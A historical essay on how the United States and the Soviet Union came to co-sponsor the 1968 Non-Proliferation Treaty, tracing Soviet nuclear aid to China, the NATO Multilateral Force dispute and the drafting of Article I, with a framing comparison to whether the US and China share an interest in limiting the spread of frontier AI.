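# US–Soviet co-sponsorship of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the question of a shared US–Chinese interest in limiting the spread of frontier AI

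## Stopping others and limiting each other: the terms of the question

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to a disarmament conference in Geneva. *Disarmament and Related Matters*, the United Nations yearbook chapter on that year, calls them "identical but separate drafts". After further bargaining they became the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and is still in force.

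The two sponsors had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. The American stockpile peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads, according to FAS's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013), while the Soviet stockpile was still growing. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris 2013) estimates that the two countries built about 97 percent of all the warheads ever made and that the world total did not peak until 1986, so nearly all of the growth after 1967 must have been Soviet. Neither draft required its sponsor to dismantle any weapons or to stop building them.

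The conference was the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), which Washington and Moscow had set up by bilateral agreement in 1961, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a declassified internal history. It had five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight nonaligned ones: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France left its seat empty because President de Gaulle thought the conference was a propaganda exercise. Communist China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964, had no seat there or at the United Nations. The American and Soviet delegates had real influence as co-chairmen. Attempts to create working groups had failed, so business went through the co-chairmen's meetings, the plenary sessions and an occasional informal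 session. Once the co-chairmen agreed on a text, everyone else had to react to it. Burns (1969) recounts in *The Nonproliferation Treaty* that the committee spent most of its effort on this one treaty from the end of July 1965 until April 1968.

### Two kinds of proliferation

Horizontal proliferation is the spread of a weapon to new holders. Vertical proliferation is an increase in the number or power of the weapons that existing holders have. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), applies this second term to improvements in existing stockpiles, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) applies it to states that modernise their warheads and delivery systems.

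An agreement can stop other states from getting a weapon without limiting the states that already have it. If two nuclear powers promise not to give the bomb to any other state, each can still build a thousand more without breaking that promise. Likewise, a ceiling on two arsenals does not by itself prevent another country from building its first weapon. Incumbents are the powers that already have the capability and would gain from others not getting it, and third parties are any states or groups outside the leading pair. Incumbents protect a position they both enjoy when they stop third parties, but to limit each other, each has to give up something it might have used against the other and worry about cheating. It would therefore not be very surprising if two rivals could agree to stop third parties but not to limit each other.

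People have used the word "non-proliferation" for both aims, which makes this difference easy to miss. Mohamed Shaker, who sat in the ENDC for the United Arab Republic, opens his history of the treaty, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), with a 1978 United Nations statement that the goal is both to prevent any new nuclear-weapon states and to reduce and finally eliminate the weapons of the existing five. The people who first pushed for a treaty in the late 1950s had a narrower worry. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), they feared that the spread of weapons to more countries might set off nuclear wars, between small states or between the superpowers. On that reasoning, a superpower has grounds to stop newcomers even if it doesn't intend to shrink its own arsenal.

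### What the treaty asks, and of whom

The final text, as given in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to receive or make such weapons, or seek help in making them. Article III requires the non-nuclear states to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that nuclear material is not used in weapons. It also forbids every party to supply nuclear material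 or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state without those safeguards. Article IV confirms the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to exchange equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

The treaty sets no numerical limit on any state's arsenal. Only Article VI bears directly on vertical proliferation, and it calls for negotiations without setting a date or requiring a result. The August 1967 draft did not include that article, only preamble language about the parties' intention to end the arms race. Its safeguards article was left blank.

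The nonaligned members saw the imbalance at once. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967) records the objections of India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, on 28 September. He complained that Article II of the draft bound only the states without nuclear weapons and gave the others a licence to go on producing them. He also pointed out that Article I forbade help only to non-nuclear states, and asked whether one nuclear power could then help another make more bombs. He allowed that this might be a drafting error, but the same wording is in the treaty today. Romania belonged to the Soviet alliance, but its delegate, Nicolae Ecobesco, argued the same morning that such a treaty would legalize the division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states and let the nuclear ones multiply their arsenals.

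President Johnson had already given the American answer in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (Johnson, 1967). He said the issue was now whether nations would agree to "prevent a bad situation from becoming worse", rather than that some had the weapons and others did not.

Trivedi argued that a treaty aimed only at newcomers would be ineffective as well as unfair, because the existing powers' production caused the spread. If he was right, incumbents cannot stop others without also limiting each other. The evidence from his own government is mixed. In December 1967, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told Canada's envoy that India had to keep its nuclear option open because of China and Pakistan, according to an American embassy report cited in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). China was by then one of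 the five nuclear powers, so an existing arsenal was part of her reason. But it was the newest of the five, and a freeze on American and Soviet production would not have applied to it.

### The terms for AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training such a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

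Developers can let others use a model in two ways. The first is to run it on the company's own servers, where customers send requests and receive only the answers. The company keeps the weights and can screen requests, turn customers away or cut off the service. The second is an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher on Chinese technology policy, writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that users can then run the model on machines they control, without the developer's supervision, and adapt it to build new systems. A developer that later changes its mind can take down the official copy, but other copies will still be online.

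Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. It requires only access to those outputs, so a company can guard its weights perfectly and still lose part of their value through its own customers. Advanced chips are the specialised processors on which developers train and run large models. They are physical goods, so a government can stop them at a border, which it cannot do with a file that is already on the internet.

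In 1967 Trivedi distinguished dissemination, the transfer of weapons and know-how from one state to another, from proliferation proper, by which he meant manufacture. The distinction applies fairly well to AI. Publishing a model's weights is dissemination, and training one's own model on advanced chips is manufacture. Distillation is harder to classify, because the copier builds the model but could not do so without the incumbent's product.

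The distinction between horizontal and vertical proliferation applies less neatly to AI. Whether a state had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 was a fixed fact, but the AI frontier moves. A third party that obtains today's best model may have only an ordinary one in a year or two if the leaders keep advancing, but it may have a frontier model for much longer if they stop. So incumbents that restrict AI can perhaps hope to delay others rather than exclude them permanently. Two leaders that slowed each other down would also make it easier for everyone else to catch up, unless they restricted the others too.

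The same measure can also serve either aim. Washington limits its rival when it bars the sale of chips to a Chinese company. When it bars the same sale to a buyer in another country, it may be trying to stop a third party, or only to keep the chips from reaching China indirectly. A developer that keeps its weights private withholds them from rivals and third parties alike, often for mainly commercial reasons. We therefore cannot infer a government's interest in non-proliferation from a restriction alone, without considering whom it bars.

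### Three kinds of third party

The recipient of nuclear weapons or AI may be an ally of one of the incumbents, a state aligned with neither, or a non-state actor such as a criminal or terrorist group. Two rivals could easily agree about one of these recipients and disagree about another.

Allies are the hardest countries to refuse. The National Security Archive documents show American officials in 1967 and 1968 trying to persuade West Germany, Italy and Australia to accept a treaty that all three disliked. Italians resented "second-class status". The Australian prime minister, John Gorton, did not want to renounce the bomb for twenty-five years without knowing how his region would develop, and officials of his atomic energy commission were confident that they could build one at short notice. A patron that refuses such an ally loses some of its trust, while the patron's rival gets much of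 the benefit. American officials at the time judged that Moscow had at first wanted the treaty mainly as a measure against West Germany. Washington may see an ally that runs a powerful AI model as a stronger partner, while Beijing may see it as an extension of the United States. The reverse would hold for a partner of China.

Neither incumbent has an alliance to use as leverage over unaligned states, and each may hope to win them over by being the more generous supplier. Both therefore have a motive to undercut a common policy of refusing to supply them, and refusal by one is nearly useless if the other will sell. India and Brazil were the main cases in 1967. Brazil wanted the right to develop nuclear explosives for civil engineering and saw the ban on them as an affront to its sovereignty. One country's refusal to sign could also lead to another's, as Pakistan would not sign unless India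 did. An AI agreement would face the same problem more acutely, because frontier AI has ordinary commercial uses from the start and a state that goes without it loses more than a weapon.

A non-state actor looks like the easiest case for agreement, because neither incumbent gains an ally or a regular customer by arming it. Deterrence also works badly against such a group because, as FAS points out, it has no territory on which anyone could threaten to retaliate. The words "any recipient whatsoever" in Article I cover a terrorist group as well as a state. But such a group signs no treaty and admits no inspectors, so prevention depends on how well the holders guard what they have. Even if both governments fear such groups, they may not make an equal effort, since one may care less about a group whose likely victims live in the other's country.

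A nuclear power could treat these recipients differently, and so can an AI company that serves its model from its own machines, to the extent that it can identify its customers. An open-weight release reaches all of them at once. Webster wrote in mid-2026 that Chinese developers supplied nearly all of the world's up-to-date open models, while the leading American developers did not release their best models openly. If that pattern holds, a promise to stop releasing frontier weights would require Chinese companies to give up much more than American ones. Still, China's Ministry of Commerce has discussed limits on foreign access with some of the Chinese companies, according to a Reuters report cited by Transpacifica.

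Two powers can share an interest in stopping a third party without trusting each other or having the same reasons. Each only has to care enough about keeping a technology from the third party to restrain its own friends and customers. What gave the United States and the Soviet Union that interest by August 1967, when a few years earlier they had been quarrelling over whose allies might gain access to nuclear weapons? Do the United States and China share such an interest now, and if so, which recipients does it cover? What would each have to give up to act on it?

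## 1957–1964: how each superpower came to fear its own side's bombs

In the last months of 1957, each superpower took a step that would bring its allies closer to the bomb. On 15 October, the Soviet Union signed an agreement to help China build nuclear weapons. In December, NATO leaders meeting in Paris decided to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe for the alliance to use in a war. The former Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (1999) writes in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that most people took almost twenty years to see the danger of proliferation, and that in the early years both countries helped spread atomic technology for political and ideological ends. Soviet leaders came to regret this before American leaders did.

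### Soviet help for China

*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a study based on Chinese and Russian archives, argues that Nikita Khrushchev armed China mainly to strengthen himself at home. In 1954 he wanted Mao Zedong's backing in the struggle to succeed Stalin, and agreed to help China with peaceful nuclear energy. Mao intended from the start to build a weapons programme on that help. Chinese officials kept asking for more, but Moscow repeatedly put them off, partly because it was proposing a nuclear test ban to the West and a Chinese bomb would get in the way.

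In June 1957 Khrushchev's rivals in the party leadership nearly removed him. He won and immediately sent an envoy to Beijing, who secured Mao's support. The Chinese had asked for help with bombs and missiles in June and were told only that the request had to go to Moscow. They asked again in July, and on the 22nd the chief Soviet adviser told them that his government was willing. Shen and Xia infer that Khrushchev was returning the favor, based on the timing and not on any document in which he says so. Their explanation fits better than the older view that he was a romantic believer in world revolution, because he had turned down much smaller requests a year before.

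Under the October agreement, the Soviet Union promised China a complete atomic industry. It agreed to sell uranium enrichment equipment, supply missiles, help design a test site, and hand over a "teaching model" of an atomic bomb with its blueprints. Hundreds of Soviet specialists went to China. The head of China's Institute of Physics at the time later told Shen that it had about 60 nuclear physicists when the leading Soviet adviser arrived in May 1957, and 6,000 when the adviser left in November 1959.

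Even at its most generous, Moscow withheld its latest weapons technology. The specialists could lecture only on the Soviet bomb design of 1951, and the R-2 missiles that arrived in December 1957 were a type the Soviet army had already retired. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the Chinese programme, concluded that the Soviets meant to "keep a substantial distance ahead of us".

In the summer of 1958 Chinese artillery shelled Jinmen (Quemoy), an island off the Chinese coast that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held with American support. Beijing had not consulted or warned Moscow, but Khrushchev felt obliged to issue two public statements extending Soviet nuclear protection to China, which exposed the Soviet Union to the risk of war. A smaller quarrel over an American Sidewinder air-to-air missile strained relations further. The missile had landed in China without exploding, and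 when the Chinese finally handed it over to the Soviets months later, its heat-seeking sensor was missing.

Khrushchev began to stall. Soviet officials asked China to build a special storeroom for the teaching model, then found fault with its security. By one Russian account, the model sat under guard in sealed railway cars while nobody gave the order to send it. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to Beijing that it was halting delivery because the Western powers might wreck the test-ban talks in Geneva if they learned of it. Moscow did want a test ban, so this was probably more than a pretext. But Shen and Xia give more weight to the Taiwan crisis, and they quote Timerbaev's judgement that Khrushchev feared China would drag him into a war with the United States. Mao had told a conference in Moscow in November 1957 that half of mankind might die in a nuclear war and socialism would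 still win. The remark shocked Khrushchev, but Soviet aid flowed smoothly for most of the following year. He seems to have changed his mind because he saw China start the Taiwan crisis alone.

At first he intended the halt as a warning, and other military aid continued. After a bitter quarrel between the two leaderships in October 1959 he went further, and by 23 August 1960 every Soviet specialist in the Chinese nuclear industry had gone home, taking important blueprints with them.

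Selezneva, in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, writes that the cooperation ended before any "tangible transfers". That is true of the bomb itself, but the Soviets had already given China substantial help towards making one. By September 1960, nine of the thirty nuclear industrial projects they had promised were complete, and China had thousands of trained people. Shen and Xia conclude that the Soviet withdrawal may have slowed China considerably without stopping it, and may even have hardened Mao's resolve. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision to withhold the teaching model a "blunder" because it came too late to prevent a Chinese bomb and left Moscow with no leverage over the programme.

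### The Multilateral Force

The United States never promised to give an ally its own nuclear weapons. Under the NATO arrangement of 1957, American forces kept custody of the warheads in Europe, and only the president could release them, as Alberque (2017) explains in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*. NATO forces would then fit the released warheads to aircraft, artillery and missiles and use them. This is an example of nuclear sharing, in which allies take part in planning, hosting or using another state's nuclear weapons.

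The arrangement did not reassure Europeans. The Soviet Union had launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, which suggested that Soviet missiles could soon reach American cities, and many Europeans doubted that the United States would then fight a nuclear war for them. France tested its own bomb in 1960. American officials worried most that West Germany would follow.

The United States responded by proposing to share more with its allies. In December 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter proposed a NATO nuclear force, later known as the Multilateral Force (MLF), beginning with five American submarines armed with Polaris missiles. Planners in the Kennedy administration later preferred twenty-five surface ships with eight missiles each. The participating countries would jointly own and pay for the fleet, and every ship would have a crew of several nationalities so that no government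 could take part of the fleet for itself. The American president would keep a veto over any launch. Selezneva writes that, under Herter's version, coded locks on the missiles would have enforced that veto.

The plan offered West Germany a voice in nuclear decisions and a place on the ships. Washington hoped that Bonn would in return lose interest in having its own bomb or joining a European nuclear bloc outside NATO. According to *Non-Proliferation and the Dynamics of the Middle Cold War* (2007), some American supporters of the plan, such as George Ball and Walt Rostow, thought it would bind the Atlantic countries together, while President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, saw it as the least unattractive way to keep West Germany non-nuclear. The Defense Department thought the extra missiles redundant.

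The West Germans may not have wanted the bomb as much as others feared. Selezneva calls them the only strong proponents of the MLF and quotes their defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, as saying that possession of nuclear weapons was the "decisive criterion of sovereignty", but her source for the quotation is a statement by the Soviet news agency TASS. British ministers disagreed over whether Bonn really wanted the MLF or was only trying to please Washington. According to *Non-Proliferation and the Dynamics of the Middle Cold War*, it eventually became clear that Bonn could do without it.

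Moscow believed the MLF would give West Germany a share of control over nuclear weapons. The Americans pointed to the president's veto, but a president could give that up, and German officers would work beside the missiles and learn how to operate them. Soviet diplomats argued that this already amounted to access to nuclear weapons. An article in the Soviet legal journal *Soviet State and Law* compared the plan to the appeasement of Germany in the late 1930s. The Soviet Union had never given its own allies access to its nuclear weapons, and it wanted NATO to follow the same rule. Those allies had their own reason to agree, because they expected a nuclear war in Europe to be fought on their soil. In 1958 Poland had proposed removing all nuclear weapons from both German states, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

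Neither government wanted West Germany to have a bomb, but they disagreed about how to prevent it. The Americans thought a share in the fleet would keep West Germany from getting a bomb, while the Soviets thought it would be the first step toward one.

### The Irish resolution

Ireland had been urging the United Nations since 1958 to act against the spread of nuclear weapons. On 4 December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that called for an international agreement. Under it, the nuclear states would promise not to relinquish control of their weapons, or pass on the information needed to make them, to states that had none. Those states would promise not to manufacture nuclear weapons "or otherwise acquire control" of them.

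Both superpowers could vote for the resolution because it did not define "control". In the American view, a president who could forbid a launch had not relinquished control, no matter where the missile was or who was stationed with it, so warheads in West Germany and a fleet with mixed crews were both acceptable. In the Soviet view, a country that helped own and operate the missiles gained some control over them, so the resolution ruled out the fleet. The resolution only asked states to seek an agreement, so voting for it committed neither government to a definition. It also did not call for any limits on existing arsenals.

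Alberque describes American policy in these years as an attempt both to support the Irish effort and to reassure allies so that they would not want bombs. In August 1962 Moscow told Beijing that it had accepted an American proposal to ban transfers, according to *Clashes on the Frontiers*, an online history. In April 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk discussed non-proliferation with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The State Department's *April 1963*, a list of documents, includes a draft declaration against transfer with the record of their talk. No agreement followed while the MLF remained on offer, and Washington did not give up the fleet until 1965–1966.

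### American approaches to Moscow about China

By then Kennedy was more worried about China than about Germany. One of his advisers recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s", as Burr and Richelson (2000) report in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. Kennedy had raised the subject with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

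In January 1963 Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, wrote to Kennedy suggesting a bargain with Moscow. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) summarises the letter. Harriman thought the two governments might together compel China to stop its nuclear programme, because Washington feared a nuclear China, Moscow feared a nuclear Germany, and each had some reason to share the other's fear. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff delivered a study of ways to force China to accept a test ban, ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons plants. They too judged joint action with the Soviets the best method. But when Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, tried to discuss China privately over lunch on 17 May, the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, refused to discuss it and objected to the MLF, the proposed NATO nuclear force.

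Harriman went to Moscow in July 1963 to negotiate the test ban. The British, who were also in the talks, agreed beforehand that China was such a sensitive subject that Harriman should raise it with Khrushchev alone, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department of State*. On 15 July Kennedy instructed Harriman to find out how Khrushchev thought China's nuclear development might be limited or prevented, and whether he would take action himself or accept American action.

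In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*, Harriman reported on 18 July that Khrushchev and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had brushed aside the subject of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which Harriman had been using to "hammer away at China". He proposed to play the subject down, because if he persisted the Soviets would probably bring up the MLF and he would have to retreat. Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) relates that on 27 July he reported another conversation, in which Khrushchev would not even admit to being worried about the Chinese programme.

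William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told an interviewer in 1964 that Kennedy would have given up the proposed multilateral nuclear fleet (MLF) to get Soviet cooperation against China, "if necessary physically", and had mused aloud about an anonymous aircraft destroying the Chinese nuclear plants. If Foster was right, Harriman does not seem to have had permission to offer that trade, since he avoided the subject of the MLF.

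Khrushchev was almost certainly only pretending to be indifferent to a Chinese bomb. In September 1963 the State Department's intelligence chief, Hughes (1963), in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, judged from that summer's public quarrel between Moscow and Beijing that the Soviet leaders clearly opposed one. They refused to help stop it because Khrushchev was competing with Mao for the loyalty of communist parties around the world, and a plot with Washington against another communist state would have given Mao proof that the Soviets had sold out. Moscow had also withdrawn its aid to China three years earlier, so it had little left to threaten China with except force.

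The Johnson administration again sought Soviet cooperation against China's nuclear program. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had argued since late 1963 that a nuclear China would pose no major military threat and that an American attack without Soviet partnership would do heavy political damage. On 15 September 1964, with a Chinese test apparently close, the president's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked American strike but still saw possibilities for joint action with the Soviets. Bundy spoke to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, on 25 September, but the Soviets would not sanction military action.

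The superpowers' shared dislike of a third country's bomb was therefore not enough to make them act together against it. An attack on China would have harmed Moscow more than Washington, by damaging Soviet standing among communists and perhaps starting a war on the Soviet border. Promising not to hand over nuclear weapons required much less sacrifice. The Soviets had already stopped helping China, and the Americans had never meant to give up their veto, so each could make that promise without turning on an ally, if they could agree on what it required in West Germany.

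### The Chinese test and the forecasts

China exploded its first atomic bomb at Lop Nur, in its western desert, on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected a plutonium device and were surprised to find that the Chinese had used enriched uranium. Soviet engineers had been installing equipment at China's enrichment plant in Lanzhou until July 1960. Most forecasts of the test date had been too early. In December 1960 the CIA thought 1963 was the most likely year, while air force analysts said a test might come in late 1961.

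Predictions about other countries were further off. In February 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that eight more countries, beginning with China, could join the four nuclear powers within ten years. By February 1973 China had done so, and by most accounts Israel had built bombs without announcing them. In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 nuclear-armed countries. India exploded a device in 1974 and South Africa built its first around the end of the decade, which brought the number of nuclear-armed countries to about eight.

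Kennedy warned of what might happen without international controls, which he and his successors then worked to establish, so the low total does not prove that he was wrong to worry. Robert Johnson made a narrower prediction in June 1964. He argued that a Chinese bomb would give India a reason to build one, and that Japan might then follow. India tested a nuclear device ten years later, but Japan has never built a bomb.

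## 1965–1966: the dispute over NATO and the words that settled it

On 25 November 1964, about six weeks after the Chinese test, President Johnson appointed a task force to review American policy on the spread of nuclear weapons. Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, led it. In January 1965 the Gilpatric Committee recommended a non-proliferation treaty and talks with Moscow on reducing both sides' strategic arms. Selezneva writes that the report did not change American policy immediately, but that many of its ideas guided that policy later.

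Johnson's senior advisers had not settled whether they wanted such a treaty, according to the U.S. Department of State's declassified history. On 23 November Rusk had asked whether the United States should go on opposing proliferation at all. He did not see why the Americans should have to be the ones to use nuclear weapons against China, and he thought it might be better in some situations for Japan and India to have their own. McNamara doubted that either country would ever have an adequate deterrent. Rusk accepted that the policy should continue, but in December he raised a narrower option, in which the five nuclear powers would declare that they would not transfer weapons and other countries would promise nothing. Foster, the head of the arms control agency, wanted a treaty that bound both groups.

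Many of the officials who resisted Foster also disliked proliferation, but they put NATO first. In August 1964 he had proposed to assure Moscow that the planned NATO fleet, the MLF, would never become an additional independent nuclear power. State Department officials replied that this would damage relations with West Germany and strengthen de Gaulle's supporters without making the Soviets more likely to sign. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a bigger effort for a treaty while the MLF talks were at a critical stage, and in December they added that such an effort would pre-empt Gilpatric's conclusions. Many of the advisers also thought West Germany would not sign until the fleet existed.

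Gilpatric's report did not end this resistance. In April 1965 Foster warned that the United States might never get the fleet and might lose the treaty while it waited. He suggested telling Moscow privately that Washington would not press its allies to join. A week later the president's advisers recommended continued support for the fleet, but agreed to offer Moscow a treaty that would neither forbid nor permit transfers to groups of states.

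### The two drafts of 1965

By the summer of 1965 Britain had its own draft treaty, which forbade nuclear powers to transfer control of their weapons to "any association of States". The West Germans objected that this would rule out a European federation that decided by majority vote. On 16 July the American ambassador in London warned that the two governments were on a "collision course". The next day Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, drafted a substitute. The British turned it down, but the United States used Fisher's wording in the draft treaty it submitted in Geneva on 17 August.

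Under Article I of the American draft, a nuclear state could not transfer weapons "into the national control of any non-nuclear State", either directly or through an alliance. It also could not do anything else to increase the number of states and organisations "having independent power to use nuclear weapons". The words "national" and "independent" left room for the MLF. A jointly owned fleet would not be under the control of any one nation, and a fleet that needed American consent to fire would have no independent power. Because the draft limited only the total number of such powers, a united Europe could take over the British or French weapons if the country that had owned them gave up its separate force.

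The Soviet draft followed on 24 September. It banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to the ownership or control of non-nuclear states "or groups of States", which ruled out the fleet even with an American veto. It denied those states "the right to participate in the ownership, control or use" of the weapons. It also forbade transferring the weapons, or control over their placement and use, to a non-nuclear state's soldiers, even those serving under an alliance's command. This last ban would have outlawed the wartime release of American warheads to allied forces.

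| What NATO might do | American draft, August 1965 | Soviet draft, September 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Give an ally its own bombs | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Keep American bombs in an allied country under American guard | Allowed | Probably allowed, unless the host had some control over their placement |
| Release bombs to allied crews in a war | Allowed, if the crews were under NATO command | Forbidden |
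| Consult allies on nuclear plans | Allowed | Unclear, since planning might count as participation in control or use |
| Build a jointly owned fleet with an American veto | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Build a European force without an American veto | Allowed only if Britain or France kept a veto or merged its own weapons into the force | Forbidden |

US officials could not tell whether the Soviets meant to outlaw arrangements that had existed since 1957. Spurgeon Keeny, who worked on the National Security Council staff, wrote in October that he would read the Soviet language as banning them unless the two sides clearly agreed otherwise. Alberque recounts that Keeny also thought the Soviets might drop the language if the Americans dropped the MLF. A statement attached to the Soviet draft attacked the MLF but did not mention the existing arrangements. When Rusk asked the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin,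 whether the draft was aimed at those arrangements, Dobrynin answered only that it was aimed at proliferation.

Keeny had probably guessed right. In October 1963 Khrushchev had told his Warsaw Pact allies that he would not oppose NATO's nuclear sharing as long as a treaty constrained West Germany. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, objected vehemently and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces by name. East Germany asked Moscow to at least keep opposing nuclear sharing in public. After Khrushchev fell in October 1964, the allies pressed his successors to take a harder line. The 1965 draft may therefore have been severe partly because of Polish and East German pressure, and Moscow may have included some of the terms to bargain them away.

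### How the United States gave up the fleet

Johnson lost interest in the MLF well before he gave it up. In December 1964 he told his officials to stop pressing the allies to agree on it, though some in the State Department carried on. Britain proposed an alternative, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, which would combine British bombers and submarines with American submarines and a small mixed-crew element. Alberque writes that Johnson considered the British plan unworkable and thought any version the West Germans liked would put off the British. In December 1965 the *New York Times* published a mock obituary of the MLF.

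The US Atomic Energy Act was also an obstacle to the fleet. It forbade the president to transfer nuclear weapons to another country, so Congress would probably have had to amend it before the fleet could receive any warheads. On 18 January 1966 Senator John Pastore introduced a resolution in support of non-proliferation. According to Selezneva, who draws on two participants in the negotiations, the debate on the resolution showed that the Senate would not let American weapons go to the fleet, and the congressional committee in charge of the act was unlikely to loosen it. Around the same time, the Soviet delegation in Geneva called the fleet the principal obstacle to a treaty and indicated that it could sign one that banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to a multilateral group within an alliance. George Bunn, the American arms control agency's lawyer, recalled that Washington took this as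 a hint that Moscow would relax its objections to the rest of NATO's arrangements.

The West Germans still wanted a part in nuclear decisions. In the spring of 1965 McNamara had proposed giving them one through a committee in which allied defence ministers would discuss nuclear planning. American officials called this "software", as opposed to the "hardware" of a fleet. A working group of the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey met in Washington in February 1966 to study the Soviet threat, the forces available and the likely results of a nuclear war. In April Johnson ordered his departments to develop this kind of consultation, and in December NATO made it permanent with the Nuclear Planning Group. West German ministers could now see and discuss American plans but would own no part of the weapons.

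Moscow at first attacked the committee as fiercely as it had attacked the fleet. In January 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to Johnson that the Soviet Union would act to protect itself if West Germany got access to nuclear weapons through a fleet, through "some 'atomic committee'" or in any other way. Johnson replied that proliferation happened when a non-nuclear nation acquired its own weapons, or the right or ability to fire someone else's without the "explicit concurrent decision" of an existing nuclear power. A planning committee clearly did not count as proliferation under this definition, but neither did the MLF, which Moscow would not accept. By June Dobrynin was telling Foster that the Soviet government was not worried about NATO's existing arrangements or fuller consultation.

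### The autumn of 1966

In July 1966 Fisher tried out a simpler text on Alexei Roshchin, the new Soviet delegate in Geneva, on the understanding that neither man was committing his government. The text banned transfer to any non-nuclear government but did not mention groups of governments. Timerbaev, who took part in the negotiations that followed, quotes Fisher's instructions. If Roshchin asked about the omission, Fisher was to say he was looking for simple wording that might avoid past difficulties, and explain no further. Roshchin noticed the omission and said the text was a step forward but no basis for negotiation. On 30 August Foster told Rusk that no treaty was possible unless it also banned transfer through a group.

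The Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, came to New York in September with instructions that already conceded a good deal. His ministry had decided that consultation in McNamara's committee need not prevent a treaty. It expected China to denounce the treaty as collusion between Moscow and Washington, but judged that the benefits outweighed this. It also told the party leadership that ten countries might soon begin making nuclear weapons. The ten included India, Japan, Israel, Sweden and Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, as well as West Germany, which the ministry considered especially dangerous.

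Rusk and Gromyko met on 22 September. Rusk proposed that the two governments write Articles I and II together. He said they could not force anyone to sign, but they would have more influence over others once they agreed. Gromyko said he would be fully satisfied if the MLF and the British alternative were really dead. He also insisted that the two governments interpret the treaty the same way.

The next day the Soviet delegation accused the United States before the General Assembly of leaving loopholes for West Germany. Rusk complained sharply to Gromyko when they met on 24 September, but the main concessions came at that meeting. Gromyko accepted that the treaty should list only what it prohibited and should cover warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carry them, and he did not ask for a ban on consultation. According to the American record, they also agreed that the treaty would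 not govern control of nuclear weapons in a general war, when "all bets are off". Two days later the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, told Johnson in Washington that nobody expected a hardware solution any longer.

A small working group under Foster and Roshchin then negotiated at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel. The Soviets gave up their bans on "participation" in nuclear arrangements, "access" to the weapons, their "emplacement" on allied territory and sharing information about how to use them. In return, the Americans accepted a ban on transfer to a non-nuclear state "individually or collectively with other members of a military alliance or group of States". Foster and Roshchin agreed on 30 September to recommend this text.

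Johnson rejected it at Camp David that weekend. By one participant's account, he said there would be no transfer of nuclear weapons, because American law prohibited it and the public opposed it, but that he would not exclude "a bloc solution" in the future. He did not want to let the Germans down more than he had to. He had no plan for such a solution but refused to rule it out in writing. Timerbaev's account suggests that the problem was the reference to alliances, which would have publicly shown West Germany that the two superpowers had made a rule about NATO.

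The negotiators spent the next two months looking for words that would ban the fleet without mentioning it. One American version referred to a state's membership of an alliance but left out the word "collectively", and the Soviets rejected it because it might still allow a jointly owned force. The two sides finally agreed to ban the transfer, directly or indirectly, of nuclear weapons or control over them "to any recipient whatsoever". The phrase covered alliances, fleets and federations without naming them.

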